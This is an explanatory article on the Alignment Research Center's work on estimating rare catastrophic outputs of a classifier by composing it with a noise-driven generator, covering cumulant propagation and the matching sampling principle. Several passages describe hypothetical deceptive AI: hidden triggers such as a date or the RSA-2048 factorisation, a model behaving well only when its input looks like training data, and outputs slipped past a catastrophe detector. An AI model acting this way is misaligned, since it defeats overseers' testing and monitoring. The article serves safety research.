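# Explaining a classifier on real data by joining it to a generator fed with random noise

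## What does it mean to explain a classifier on a distribution of inputs?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and returns a label or a score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. The results depend on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights, but reading them does not reveal why the network labels a particular picture a cat. The field of interpretability tries to explain such decisions.

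The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, considers a network explained when one can work out from its weights how it behaves on average over a specified range of inputs. This is easiest when the inputs are pure random noise, because the statistics of noise can be written down in full, unlike those of photographs or text. One proposed workaround treats such data as the output of a second network, a generator, that turns noise into realistic inputs.

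### Average behaviour as a safety question

A classifier f gives each input x a score f(x), and an input distribution D assigns a probability to every possible input. The average behaviour of f on D, written E[f(x)], is the sum of its scores on all possible inputs, each weighted by that input's probability. When f returns only 0 or 1, this average is the probability that f returns 1. For example, if f returns 1 for pictures it labels "cat" and 0 for all others, E[f(x)] is the share of pictures labelled "cat". Accuracy is also an average of this kind, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks that serve as test cases, treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of such an average, deduced from the network's structure.

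Explaining a classifier requires specifying the distribution of inputs, because the same weights have a different average output on holiday photographs than on television static. An explanation of the classifier's behavior on static may be useless for photographs.

Some safety questions also take this form. Let M be an AI model and let C be a "catastrophe detector", a program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Then C(M(x)) is a classifier, and its average over D is the probability of a catastrophic output. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2025) sketches a training scheme that uses this average. One process searches for input distributions that raise it, while another adjusts M to lower it. ARC concedes that a model more capable than the detector might slip catastrophic outputs past it. The scheme also requires repeatedly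 computing the average for very rare events. The detector may be far slower than the model it checks, so running it on every output after release is not a substitute.

### Why sampling fails for rare events

The usual way to estimate a classifier's average score is to draw N inputs at random from D, run the classifier on each and take the mean of the scores. The expected squared error is the variance of f(x) divided by N, so taking 100 times as many samples cuts the typical error by a factor of ten. This formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, which is a large part of why sampling is hard to improve on. If a classifier labels 30% of pictures as cats, an estimate from 10,000 random pictures will usually be within about half a percentage point of the true figure.

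Now suppose the event has a probability of one in a million. In 99 out of 100 cases, ten thousand samples will contain no instance of it, so the estimate will be zero. An event with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly give the same estimate. Wu and Hilton (2024) describe this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. When the probability is well below 1/N, where N is the number of samples, the sample mean is nearly always 0 and cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

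An event of probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the squared error of sampling with N samples is roughly p/N. Guessing zero without running the network has a squared error of p², which makes it the better estimate once p drops below 1/N. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) also makes this comparison. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a lay account of the programme, concludes that a small squared error means little for a rare event unless it is compared with the probability itself.

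Even a one-in-a-million failure rate matters for a widely used language model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that a million queries a day at that rate produce about one harmful output daily. They also put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely response, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Here the input is fixed and the randomness comes from the model's choice of words, but the arithmetic of rare events is the same as for random inputs. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise expect failures that developers never see in testing to appear in public use.

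Wu and Hilton also worry that an input that was extremely rare in testing can become common later, especially when people search for it, as they do with "jailbreak" prompts that defeat a model's safety training. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that behaves as intended until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032, and then behaves completely differently. Tests before 2032 would almost never trigger the change. Wu and colleagues note that training on samples has the same problem, because if a dangerous event never occurs during training, the training doesn't correct for it.

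Importance sampling improves on brute force by drawing from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then multiplying each result by the ratio of the two probabilities to correct for the change. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates this way with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on language models of one to four layers, importance sampling also beat their attempts to extrapolate from the network's internal activity, so the evidence from trained language models has so far favoured importance sampling. But it must find inputs that cause the event, and a trigger could defeat any search if it depends on a cryptographic hash function, which Hilton notes is quick to compute and very hard to run backwards. Even when a search succeeds, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding one failure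 does not establish how probable failure is.

### What knowledge of the structure can save

ARC's standard example of a better method is deliberately simple. Suppose a researcher finds that the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and understands the model and the input distribution well enough to see that the conditions are independent. Each holds with probability 10⁻⁶, so the probability of catastrophe is their product, 10⁻¹⁸. A researcher without this knowledge would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to expect a single case. With it, ARC estimates that about 3 million are enough, roughly a million to estimate the probability of each condition, because the researcher can then multiply the three estimates. A researcher who also understood why each condition holds as often as it does could do without some of those samples too.

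This approach depends on assuming independence, which David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, questions in *Low Probability Estimation*. He imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, where each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying these frequencies gives a probability of 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones, and if the three properties always came together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. This correlation comes from what people type and may not be encoded in the model's weights. According to Matolcsi, ARC holds that an estimate needs to reflect only the correlations encoded in the model. He accepts this as a reasonable standard but doubts that the resulting estimates would predict how often a real system misbehaves.

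ARC's example escapes the objection because it assumes an understanding of D from the start. With noise inputs the assumption costs nothing.

### Estimating by deduction

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows deductively from the structure of the network, and contrasts this with inductive reasoning from samples. In its clearest example, a sampler and a mechanistic estimator get the same evidence about a network that takes n bits as input, and so has 2ⁿ possible inputs. A crude preliminary argument suggests that the network's average output is 0. Both methods then run the network on the same hundred inputs, and it returns 1 every time.

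The sampler's estimate is 1, because it treats the hundred inputs as representative of all the others. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for any sizeable n. It counts the hundred known cases and keeps the preliminary value of 0 for the rest, because nothing in the network's structure connects them to the cases examined. The sampler may very well be right here. ARC's answer is that if the network always returns 1, there is a reason for it, and a short statement of that reason exists. A mechanistic estimator may return 1 only when it has that statement.

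*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, extends the rule to everything inside the network. If two internal units rise and fall together on a hundred samples, a mechanistic method may not infer that they do so in general. The reason is that a deceptive model, or one of its parts, might look harmless on every input anyone tries. A mechanistic method may still pick at random which cases to examine, as long as the results aren't used to draw conclusions about the other cases.

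A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. Before any analysis, one might guess that a network choosing among ten options has 10% accuracy. This guess is very crude, but it is mechanistic, as ARC observes in *AlgZoo*. ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton says that few hard cases remain, but still too many for an outsider to apply the test without help.

ARC argues that deduction can keep up with sampling by considering a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output seems like it should be 0.5 but is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. A gap that large cannot be an accident of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated outputs, so some structure must be responsible, perhaps different parts of the circuit reusing the same inputs. For example, in the small circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), treating the two brackets as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the true average is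 1/8 because both brackets contain x₂. Someone who knows about the shared input can correct the estimate without any samples.

Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and slightly fewer than half of the 1,024 settings of those bits give a 1. Nothing explains the shortfall, so the estimator has to check all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it can check those and assume that half of the rest give a 1. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, which is a modest improvement. Cases like this are why ARC aims in general only to match sampling. The large gains should come where there is a lot of structure to exploit, as ARC expects there to be in trained networks.

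### Advice that nobody needs to read

"Only the first 10 bits matter" is an example of what this literature calls advice, a formal description of structure in the weights, which the estimator receives along with the weights themselves. ARC also calls it an explanation, though Hilton admits that word may be a poor choice because no person has to understand the advice. Formally, it is a string of bits. In practice, it might contain a factorisation of a weight matrix or a list of the correlations worth tracking. It can be as large and opaque as the network.

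Most interpretability researchers want an explanation that a person can follow, and accept that it will be partial. ARC wants a complete explanation and doesn't require that a person can follow it. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, illustrates the difference with a chess-playing network in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026). An adequate explanation should let an algorithm predict how often the network will beat a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing out the games, but it would not teach anyone the rules of chess.

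Advice is also weaker than a mathematical proof. A proof about a network must allow for every way its parts could interact, including ways that make no difference in practice, and for large networks the guarantees become too loose to be useful. An earlier ARC essay, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, proposes assuming that there is no structure until someone points some out, then revising the estimate. Its example is a haphazard-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and an OR gate joins the two. A statement OR its negation is always true, so the output is always TRUE. Establishing this pattern takes 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates, while brute force takes 256 checks. This explanation happens to amount to a proof, but ARC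 does not expect that to be typical.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says how good a mechanistic estimate ought to be. Take a network f with weights θ, and split its input into two parts: a context c and the remaining input x. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a piece of advice no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

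1. The estimator runs in time proportional to 1/ε² runs of the network, which is what it costs to draw 1/ε² samples.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no worse than that of those samples: E_c[(estimate(c) − E_x[f(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x f(c, x)].
3. It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the familiar variance divided by the number of samples, since the number of samples is 1/ε².

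The context prevents the advice from simply stating the answer. Without a context, the advice could be "the average is 0.42", which is short, quick to use and perfectly accurate, but explains nothing. Because the advice must be fixed before c is drawn, it has to serve for whatever c comes up, and a table of answers for every context would exceed the limit on length. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context might encode an arbitrary computer program, and advice written beforehand cannot describe the structure of a program that hasn't been chosen yet.

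The limit on length also has a practical purpose, because ARC wants to learn the advice alongside the weights with a comparable amount of computation. ARC also thinks it would be a strange coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its own size. The basic principle is only that good advice exists. In a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", the advice can also be found. For any training procedure, there should be an explaining procedure that takes the same random seed, follows the training and produces the advice in a comparable amount of time. If explaining takes as much computation as training, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe. The estimator does not have to verify the advice it receives. Suppose the training procedure tried a great many settings of the weights and kept an extraordinarily unlucky one. An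 explainer that had followed the search could record this fact, but no short argument from the finished weights would demonstrate it.

Wu and colleagues themselves call the conjecture bold. The best support so far comes from networks with random weights, where the estimator needs no advice because, as *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* puts it, there is no structure to point out. Training introduces structure. *AlgZoo* includes a trained network of 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, and ARC's researchers could not estimate that accuracy mechanistically as well as sampling does. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly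 superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

Even if the principle were proved, it would not apply directly to a working image classifier. ARC states it for inputs made of uniformly random bits, and its work on particular networks mostly uses Gaussian noise, in which each input number is an independent draw from a bell curve. The inputs that matter in practice come from distributions that people know only through examples. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that deduction cannot establish how often users ask for help with homework; someone has to count the requests. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another of Matolcsi's critiques, an ARC researcher says that everything in a purely computational system should have an explanation. Only an unknown input distribution, in this view, forces researchers to take regularities they have observed as given, such as "Obama" tending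 to follow "Barack". A footnote in *Competing with sampling* suggests that the principle might still apply to pictures of animals if the network under study begins with a generator that makes the picture out of random noise.

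## How does adding a generator turn structured inputs into random noise?

The Alignment Research Center sketches the construction only in the footnote to *Competing with sampling*, using a classifier for pictures of animals as its example. A generative model makes an animal picture from random noise, and the classifier takes this picture as its input. Together they form the single network under study, which takes noise and returns a label.

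The construction has three steps:

1. Draw noise z from a simple distribution, such as independent standard Gaussians (with mean 0 and variance 1) or uniform random bits.
2. Run the generator on it to get an input x = g(z).
3. Run the classifier on that input to get f(x) = f(g(z)).

The first two steps define a distribution over inputs, D_g. The probability of an input under D_g is the total probability of all the noise values that g turns into it. The average score of the classifier on generated inputs therefore equals the average output of the composed network on noise:

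E[f(x)] over x drawn from D_g = E[f(g(z))] over noise z.

A small example shows why the two sides are equal. Let z be two random bits, and let g map 00 and 01 to picture A, 10 to picture B and 11 to picture C. Under D_g, picture A has probability 1/2 and the other two have probability 1/4 each, so the left side is f(A)/2 + f(B)/4 + f(C)/4. The right side averages over the four settings of the bits, giving (f(A) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C))/4, which is the same sum. With Gaussian noise, the sums become integrals and the same argument applies. It requires no assumptions about g, so it holds even if g is a poor generator or maps many noise values to the same picture.

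The right side is easier to reason about because the distribution of z is known exactly and everything else is arithmetic with known weights. Nobody can write down how the pixels of a photograph depend on one another, but in the composed network, g's calculations produce those dependencies. This partly answers David Matolcsi's objection that being untrue, unnecessary and unkind may occur together in prompts for reasons outside the model's weights. If g is a text generator that has learned from real prompts to produce the three properties together, its weights encode the correlation, and an estimate for the composed network has to account for it.

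The same step works for estimating how often a model M produces an output that a catastrophe detector C flags. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) already treats M followed by C as one larger network, and putting a generator g in front gives C(M(g(z))). The search for dangerous input distributions in ARC's training scheme then becomes a search over g's weights. ARC describes a simple version in which the inputs are Gaussian and the search adjusts only their means and covariances. A generator with a single linear layer produces Gaussian inputs of this kind.

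### How existing generators fit the scheme

The simplest generator is a stored list of examples. The noise picks a position in the list, g returns the example at that position, and the composed average is the ordinary average over the stored examples. ARC discusses this case and points out that it works poorly for rare failures, because if nobody can find an input that causes a catastrophe, the list won't contain one and the calculated probability will be exactly zero. A generator is useful for studying rare failures only if it can produce plausible inputs beyond its training examples.

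*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares the main families of generator by where randomness enters. Generative adversarial networks and normalizing flows draw a vector of noise once, then turn it into an output with no further random choices, so they already have the form g(z) that the construction needs. A variational autoencoder may add a little Gaussian noise to the finished output, in which case z must include that noise too.

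Until recently, generators that make an image in one pass through a network were generally worse than slower, many-step methods. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of features that a standard network extracts from generated and real images; lower is better. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports an FID of 1.61 for a one-pass generator with 464 million parameters that outputs pixels directly. It uses 87 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 1,574 billion for StyleGAN-XL, an earlier one-pass generator with an FID of 2.30. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29, better than most diffusion models that take up to 250 steps, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) improves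 on that result. The Wasserstein generator outputs a compressed code that a separate decoder turns into pixels, so the decoder is also part of g. The generator also takes a category such as "tiger" as input, which a further random draw can choose.

A diffusion model starts with an image of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, running a network at each one. Many versions also add a little fresh noise at each step. Such a model can be written as g(z) by collecting the starting noise and all the later draws into a single long vector z and treating the steps as successive layers of one very deep network. With 250 steps, the classifier comes after 250 runs of the denoising network. The steps normally share the same weights, which may make the analysis harder. The Alignment Research Center expects weight reuse to make random recurrent networks much harder to estimate than ordinary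 layered networks.

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate program picks one at random. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule for picking. The program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order, and stops at the first token that takes the total above u. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "fish". If u is 0.62, "cat" brings the total to 0.5 and "dog" brings it to 0.8, so the program picks "dog".

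Once u is fixed, the choice is deterministic. Draxler and colleagues prove that every later token is a deterministic function of the opening text and the random numbers drawn so far. They used this to train a model that takes the random numbers as inputs and predicts several tokens at once, which made text generation 2.4 times as fast on their benchmark. *Heads or Tails* (2025) likewise treats a language model as a deterministic function once the random numbers are explicit and the lengths of the input and output are known. The binary digits of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 are uniformly random bits, so a text generator also meets the matching sampling principle's requirement for such bits, up to rounding.

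A generator can also combine ordinary code with neural networks. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) generated 60,000 images to match CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. A program wrote each prompt by independently choosing random values for six slots in a template, including the type of object, the scene, the camera angle and the lighting. One of three text-to-image models then drew the picture at 512 by 512 pixels, and another program shrank it to 32 by 32. The template, the image model and the shrinking step together make up g, provided all the random draws are written out as its input.

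### A worked example with two numbers

A generator with two noise inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, and let

g(z) = (2z₁, z₁ + z₂).

The generated input has two coordinates, x₁ = 2z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂. They tend to rise and fall together because z₁ appears in both. The classifier f returns 1 when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 6 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 6.

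Substituting the generator into the classifier gives x₁ + x₂ = 3z₁ + z₂, so the composed network returns 1 when 3z₁ + z₂ exceeds 6. Because z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, this sum has mean zero and variance 3² + 1² = 10. Its standard deviation is about 3.16, which puts the threshold about 1.90 standard deviations above the mean. A normal table gives a probability of about 0.029 that the network returns 1. The calculation uses only the known distribution of the noise and the weights of g and f, and it needs no samples.

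Suppose someone knows how each coordinate varies but treats the two as independent. They would add the variances of x₁ and x₂, which are 4 and 2, and get a variance of 6 for the sum. This would put the threshold about 2.45 standard deviations above the mean and give a probability of about 0.007, a quarter of the true value. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 2, and the calculation leaves out twice that amount, or 4. This is the same kind of mistake as overlooking the shared input x₂ in the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). It can be corrected in the same way, because the shared noise input is visible in the weights of g.

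The mistake matters more for rarer events. If the threshold is 12 instead of 6, the true probability is about 7 in 100,000, but the calculation that ignores the correlation gives about 5 in 10 million, which is too low by a factor of about 150.

This generator is linear, so its output is still Gaussian, and two variances and a covariance describe it completely. A real image generator passes its noise through many nonlinear layers, so no such short description of its output is available. The identity still holds exactly for that generator, but it only restates the problem, and the average over noise still has to be estimated.

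### From generated inputs back to real ones

Averaging the composed network's output over random noise gives the classifier's average output on D_g, the distribution that the generator produces. In some uses, D_g is exactly the distribution of interest. For example, ARC considers a red team, a group that tries to provoke failures before a model's release. The red team might use other AI systems to modify training inputs or create dangerous ones. Such a strategy is a function from random noise to inputs, so one could try to estimate how likely it is to produce a failure, instead of running it and hoping to find one.

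More often the generator stands in for real data, and the result depends on how closely it imitates them. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, define as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when a perfect test could tell them apart. For any classifier whose scores lie between 0 and 1,

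|average of f on real inputs − average of f on generated inputs| ≤ total variation distance.

This follows from comparing f(x) with a threshold t drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For a given input x, the probability that f(x) exceeds t is f(x). The average score is therefore the probability that f(x) exceeds t, averaged over all thresholds. For each threshold, "f(x) exceeds t" is an event, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance.

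A generator with a distance of 0.001 would be extraordinarily good. If the classifier labelled 30% of its pictures "cat", the share for real pictures would be between 29.9% and 30.1%. But for an event with a real probability of one in a billion, the bound allows the generated probability to be anything from zero to slightly more than one in a thousand. Underestimates are more dangerous, since the real failure rate could be one in a thousand even if the estimate from generated inputs were zero. Training on more data is unlikely to solve this. A set of a million photographs has only about a one in a thousand chance of including a kind of picture that occurs once in a billion, so the generator will usually have no examples from which to learn how often such pictures occur.

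Current image generators are far from a distance of 0.001. For any program that tries to separate generated from real images, the share of generated images it flags minus the share of real images it flags is a lower limit on the distance. The best detector that Khan and colleagues trained flagged 99.93% of generated images and 0.04% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The distance between the two collections is therefore about 0.999, close to the maximum of 1, so the bound allows almost any error.

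Part of that distance comes from the set-up, because the three image models were not trained on CIFAR-10 and the program shrank their pictures from a much larger size. But *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) found a clear gap even with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, and attributes it to the generator's limitations. When the same study used an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to extract features from the real and generated images, the features overlapped considerably. A network trained to tell cats from trucks may hardly respond to differences that a network trained to find them can detect.

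Khan and colleagues took 17 classifiers trained on real photographs and tested them on both the real and the generated images. All 17 did worse on the generated images, by between 1.8 and 9.1 percentage points. ResNet-50, an older design, fell from 93.66% to 84.73%, and the best classifier, Swin-Base, fell from 98.83% to 96.86%. These differences are far smaller than the bound allows, but they are large relative to the error rates. ResNet-50's error rate rose from about 6% to 15%, and Swin-Base's from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Even a perfect calculation for the composed network would have given more than twice the real error rate in both cases, and these mistakes are far more common than the failures that worry safety researchers.

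The gap can be much wider when the classifier has learned from generated images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from the image model Flux-dev. The classifier labelled 95.5% of new Flux-dev pictures correctly but only 19.3% of real ones. The study suggests that the categories are easier to separate in generated images. Similarly, if ARC's training scheme repeatedly adjusts a model to do well on a generator's inputs, the estimate could improve much more than the model's behaviour on real inputs.

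Odunlami and colleagues show that a classifier can perform well on generated pictures and still fail on real ones. They used four image models to recreate photographs of big cats and bears from ImageNet, then trained classifiers on correct labels for the generated pictures and reversed labels for the real ones. The most extreme classifier had an error rate of 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones. Even an exact analysis of its average on the generated pictures could not reveal the problem. They stress that such a network would almost certainly never arise in normal training. When they trained 90 different networks normally on generated pictures, those with more errors on generated pictures also tended to have more errors on real ones. For one image model, the error rate on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in the error rate on real ones.

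That reassurance applies to networks that have no reason to treat the two kinds of input differently. ARC worries about an AI system that avoids harmful actions when its input appears to come from training. If such a system could recognise generated inputs, it could behave well on them and badly elsewhere. ARC replies that even a very accurate system would sometimes misclassify a training input as real, so its probability of catastrophe would be slightly higher than a harmless system's. A sufficiently sensitive estimate could detect this difference without matching the real-world failure rate. The argument needs a generator whose outputs sometimes pass as real, and Khan and colleagues found some evidence that this is possible. When they tested their detectors on images from a fourth model not used in training, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 18.2 points, mainly because the detectors classified more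 generated images as real. Even the best detector missed about 8% of that model's images.

### Inputs that no practical generator can supply

Some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of the factorisation of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone with the two primes can check them by multiplying, but finding them would take existing computers an impractically long time. A model could act catastrophically whenever its input includes these primes. ARC would like to train this behaviour out without first factorising the number, so the search for dangerous inputs has to allow for distributions that nobody can sample from.

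A very short program that prints the two primes would be a suitable generator. Such a program exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to write it. A generator that prints random strings of 1,024 bits would produce one of the primes with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. A correct estimate for that composed network would be practically zero, even after somebody published the factorisation and the primes began to appear in real inputs. ARC makes the general point that uniformly random inputs are certain to include any catastrophic inputs that exist, but these may be unrealistic and make up only a small part of what a model will meet in practice.

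A test can describe such inputs without producing them. Let A be the event that the noise, read as a pair of numbers, is the correct factorisation. The model's probability of catastrophe given A is the probability that A and a catastrophe both occur, divided by the probability of A. Both are averages over plain noise, so the ratio is well defined even though sampling could never estimate it. A mechanistic estimator would have to estimate the ratio from the weights alone. Because the noise has to match both primes, the estimator would need to be accurate relative to numbers as small as 10⁻⁶¹⁶.

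This approach requires someone to think of the right test. ARC imagines a deceptive system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve, or for an event it has predicted from obscure sociological principles. A red team that doesn't know about the trigger can't build it into a generator. ARC hopes to understand future inputs as well as the AI system does, so that the estimate includes whatever information the system has about them. A generator trained only on past data would not achieve this by itself.

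Live interaction causes a different difficulty. In f(g(z)), the generator finishes before the classifier starts, but in a conversation, an AI assistant's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. The construction can handle this if a program simulates the user. The program writes the first message from some noise, the model answers, and the program writes the next message from that answer and more noise. For a fixed number of turns, the whole conversation is then a single function of the noise.

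The simulated person will differ from a real one, and the differences can add up. If the total variation distance between them is at most δ at each turn, whatever came before, then the distance between whole conversations of T turns can be as much as T times δ. A distance of 0.01 per turn, far smaller than the one measured for images, can grow to as much as 0.5 after 50 turns.

An assistant that searches the web also receives pages from computers outside the networks under study. A stored copy of the web could replace these computers in the calculation, but the live pages will change, and people may write some of them specifically to make the assistant misbehave. People who look for jailbreaks also adapt their prompts to the model. The distribution of real inputs therefore depends on the model itself, and a generator built before the model's release can reflect this only as far as its designers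 can predict what people will try.

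## How can an estimate be carried through the composed network without sampling?

Calculating the composed network's average output exactly is far too slow for a network of useful size. ARC's main approximation is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. The method starts from the statistics of the noise and approximates each layer's statistics from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

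### Cumulants, one layer at a time

When a network's input is random, so are each layer's outputs (its activations). Cumulants summarise the activations' joint distribution order by order. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant κ(X₁, X₂, X₃) measures dependence among three variables that their means and covariances don't capture, and higher-order cumulants do the same for larger groups.

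The formal definition starts from the average of a product. This average equals a sum over every way of dividing the variables into groups, where each term multiplies together one cumulant per group. For two variables,

E[X₁X₂] = κ(X₁)κ(X₂) + κ(X₁, X₂),

so κ(X₁, X₂) is the covariance. For three variables with mean zero, the third-order cumulant is simply the average of their product.

Gaussian noise is the easiest starting point because every cumulant of a Gaussian beyond the second order is zero. Each noise input has mean 0 and variance 1.

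The networks in this work are mostly multilayer perceptrons. Each layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, then applies the same function to every entry of the result. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The effect of the multiplication is easy to compute exactly. If x has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then Wx has mean Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, and the higher orders follow the same pattern. The two-number generator g(z) = (2z₁, z₁ + z₂) consists of one such multiplication.

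No such rule exists for ReLU, so the Alignment Research Center replaces it with a polynomial, because the cumulants of a polynomial's output are sums of products of the cumulants of its input. The polynomial is the one with the smallest average squared error on a Gaussian input that has the mean and variance just calculated for that unit. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the first three terms are

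ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The constant 0.399 is the exact mean of ReLU(z). If two units have Gaussian inputs of this kind with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + smaller terms.

In a random network with 256 units per layer, ρ is typically around 1/√256, or 1/16. The first term is then about 0.0156 and the second about 0.0003, so dropping the second changes the result by only 2%. For the variance of a single unit, ρ = 1, and the first term gives 0.25 when the true value is 0.341. Widening the network would not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the Gaussian variances exactly and approximate only the covariances between different units. At higher orders, they also treat cumulants with repeated units specially. When the highest order they track is odd, they keep a single number that summarises the order above it. Without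 these two corrections, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

Keeping every cumulant is impossible. A layer of 256 units has 256 means, 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones. The algorithm therefore drops nearly all cumulants above a maximum order K. In a wide network with random weights, this adds little error, because each unit sums many weakly related contributions, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is close to Gaussian. The higher-order cumulants, which take the most computation to track, also shrink faster as the width grows.

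ARC calls the general pattern "deduction–projection". A deduction step carries the description through the next operation exactly, and a projection step replaces the result with a simpler description that fits it well. In cumulant propagation the two steps are not fully separate, because the program never calculates most of the terms that projection would drop.

The pattern also works without cumulants. ARC has used it to estimate the probability that a random input leaves every unit in a single random ReLU layer at zero. The algorithm starts with the constant 1 and multiplies in one unit's condition at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the product with the best-fitting polynomial of low degree. Its estimate is the exact average of the final polynomial.

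### Results for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on untrained networks. The input, the output and every hidden layer have the same width n. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice for the start of training, and the inputs are standard Gaussian noise. The algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate the mean of each of its outputs, and the score is then averaged over many networks.

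Sampling needs 1/ε² inputs to reach a squared error of about ε². Each run takes about n² operations when the depth is fixed, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times less. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and it requires ε² to be at most about 1/n².

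Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of order 1/n^K. The table of order-K cumulants has n^K entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes about n operations per entry, or n^(K+1) in all. This is enough to match sampling. When K is at least 3, a faster version cuts the work by a factor of n, without changing the answer, by storing the largest table as a combination of smaller ones.

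Wu and colleagues ran the experiments with ReLU and checked the estimates against averages over about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the faster versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 for the same computation, occasionally more. Some version beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers the factor was about 1,000, and with one hidden layer the method is exact. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spaces samples more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. The activation functions GELU and tanh gave similar results to ReLU.

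For rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They ran third-order cumulant propagation with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower (about 2 in a million), the typical error of cumulant propagation was still under 30% of the true probability. It beat every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700. At low enough probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

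One of the alternatives used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then computed the probability from a Gaussian with those values. It did worse mainly because it left out the third-order and higher cumulants, which describe how lopsided a distribution is and how heavy its tails are.

These events are rare because many ordinary contributions happen to add up in the same direction. A trigger hidden in a trained model would be rare because training had built it into particular weights, and its effects might not show up in low-order statistics.

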